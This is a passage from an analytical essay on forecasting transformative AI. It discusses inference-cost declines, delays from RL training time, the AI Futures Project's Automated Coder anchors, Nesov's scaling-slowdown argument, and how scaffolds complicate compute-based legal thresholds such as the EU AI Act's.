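The rate of decline varies by kind of work and over time. Roodman and Bye found a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The fall was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. A newly transformative system's 50-fold excess cost might therefore disappear in 11 months. Earlier estimates for mathematics tests vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. At 3.2-fold a year, the 50-fold excess would take more than three years to disappear.

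The trend tracks the price of reaching a given score, and that price includes company profits and possibly subsidies. The price of finished work may fall more slowly because, as a reader named Mira points out in a comment under the article, real work also needs retries, checking and a person to approve the result. If a task costs $100 in model use and $20 in human review, a 13-fold fall in the price of the model lowers the total from $120 to about $28. A second 13-fold fall lowers it only to about $21.

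Some evidence suggests that running costs haven't held back progress so far. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how fast time horizons grew when it counted only results within a cost limit. The doubling time stayed near three months at each limit. Redwood warns that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make costs look lower than they are for typical work.

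### Waiting that compute does not measure

Ord's pessimistic estimate for RL was about how many FLOP it needs, but RL can be slow even when it needs very few. Suppose the trillion-parameter model trains for 300 rounds, each with 1,000 attempts at a day-long task, and each attempt takes a million tokens. The attempts in a round all run at once, so the training takes 300 days. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, including generating the attempts, it uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for pretraining. A forecast based only on FLOP would move its date back three days to account for this training.

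More chips wouldn't shorten the 300 days, because each round starts from the weights the previous round produced. To finish sooner, the developers could use shorter tasks, or make bigger changes after each round and risk making the model worse. A system that learns from sensors has the same problem when it has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a machine part to wear out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recently added part of this delay to its model. The group had assumed that a company could use a better algorithm as soon as it was found. The model now includes the time needed to train a new AI with the algorithm, which makes very fast progress after coding is automated less likely in the simulations. To allow for unforeseen delays, one of the forecasters also makes the step from automated coding to expert-level AI last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations.

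The corrections can add up to an earlier or a later date. Take a scaffolded system with a 10-fold gain, three separately trained networks and a 50-fold excess running cost, plus the 300 days of RL. At 10.7-fold growth, the changes in years are:

−1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = +1.8

This system would come almost two years later than the forecast for the single model. With a 100-fold gain, one network, a 5-fold excess cost and no slow training, it would come 1.3 years earlier than that forecast (−1.9 + 0.6). The inputs are invented and some of the delays could overlap, but the calculation shows that allowing for a scaffold doesn't automatically bring the date forward.

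### Forecasts that measure the whole system

Another approach is to extrapolate from what AI systems already do, measured with their scaffolds, tools and running costs included. The AI Futures Project does this for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which a leading AI company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This falls short of transformative AI, though Cotra thought it might be enough to start the process.

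The group's 2026 forecast uses three anchors to estimate when the milestone will arrive:

- *Time horizon.* The group considers METR's measurements a weak anchor because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.
- *Coding speed-up.* This is how much faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. The group gives it the most weight.
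- *Revenue.* The income of the leading developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The simple version of the speed-up anchor assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If it is now *u*, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *U*, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. By these estimates, the milestone would arrive in about 21 months, or in spring 2028 counting from mid-2026.

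The current speed-up is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4-fold in April 2026. METR found 1.04- to 1.2-fold in a study, but warned that this was probably too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 lengthens the wait to 44 months, until early 2030. Anthropic's surveys also suggest faster growth, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would shorten Kokotajlo's 21 months to 15.

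A measured speed-up reflects more of the system than an estimate of training compute does. An engineer who has to correct a coding agent all day saves less time, and a new harness that prevents the mistakes raises the speed-up even though the model's training compute hasn't changed. Revenue also reflects whether customers think the work is worth its price, but it can grow for other reasons, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

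The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025, and estimates that real progress has been 70–90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The three anchors give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. One of the other forecasters is more cautious and gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't slow them down.

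The agreement between the anchors is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The same people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward confirming their earlier views. All three methods also use the same model of how AI progress feeds back into research.

That model still uses training compute. Each anchor sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and the model then calculates when a company will reach it. But the group now doubts that training compute is a "single scalar that determines capability", and its website shows the capabilities index by default instead. The model still adds a fixed number of points to the index for each tenfold increase in training compute. The requirement can therefore still be stated in compute, although the evidence for it now comes from working systems.

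### If scaling slows before the system is good enough

Assuming that training compute will grow at a steady rate is risky for any forecast beyond the next few years. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that it has grown about 3.55-fold a year largely because companies keep spending more, and that this can't last without an enormous commercial success. A training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and about $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

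If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects the largest training runs to grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. AI could therefore improve very quickly in the 2020s, fall just short of some crucial ability, and then need decades of scaling to reach it. Nesov's scenario applies only if pretraining and the easy gains from scaffolds are not enough by about 2030.

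Text may also run out. Mixture-of-experts networks make good use of compute but need more text for each active parameter. Nesov estimates that a very sparse network trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest training sets disclosed in early 2025 had about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit, but even 15 repetitions would provide less than half the ideal amount.

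Nesov was unsure whether RL could make up for this. In one experiment, models trained with RL solved more problems than their base models when each had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with more attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the test). RL might therefore mostly make a model better at finding answers it could already produce. This limit is less serious for a scaffolded system with a reliable checker, because the checker can pick out one success among hundreds of attempts. Nesov also thought the public evidence for these methods went no further than competition mathematics. The proofs of open problems in 2026, which also came after the essay, show that the methods now work well beyond it.

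Commenters on the essay dispute the size and timing of the slowdown. One expects compute to keep growing about 1.56-fold a year as factories produce more chips, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another thinks progress would visibly slow only around 2031 or 2032, because researchers would need time to exhaust what they could learn with existing chips. There is no clear sign of a slowdown yet. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing through 2030.

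Whether the system includes a scaffold would matter more if effective compute grew more slowly. If physical compute grew 1.4-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, and a scaffold with a 10-fold gain would bring the date forward by 1.6 years instead of one. If algorithmic progress also fell, to 1.5-fold a year, the same scaffold would bring the date forward by three years, and one with a 100-fold gain by more than six.

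### Legal limits based on training compute

Some laws also use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so regulators would have to oversee many more models or keep raising the limit. Scaffolds create a different problem for such laws. A system could combine three separately trained networks that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25, without any one network exceeding the European threshold. A scaffold equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training compute could also let a network trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10^25. Davidson and colleagues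 point out that many more people can afford to improve a model in this way than to train one. They suggest a safety buffer that would require protective measures before a model by itself reaches a dangerous level of ability.
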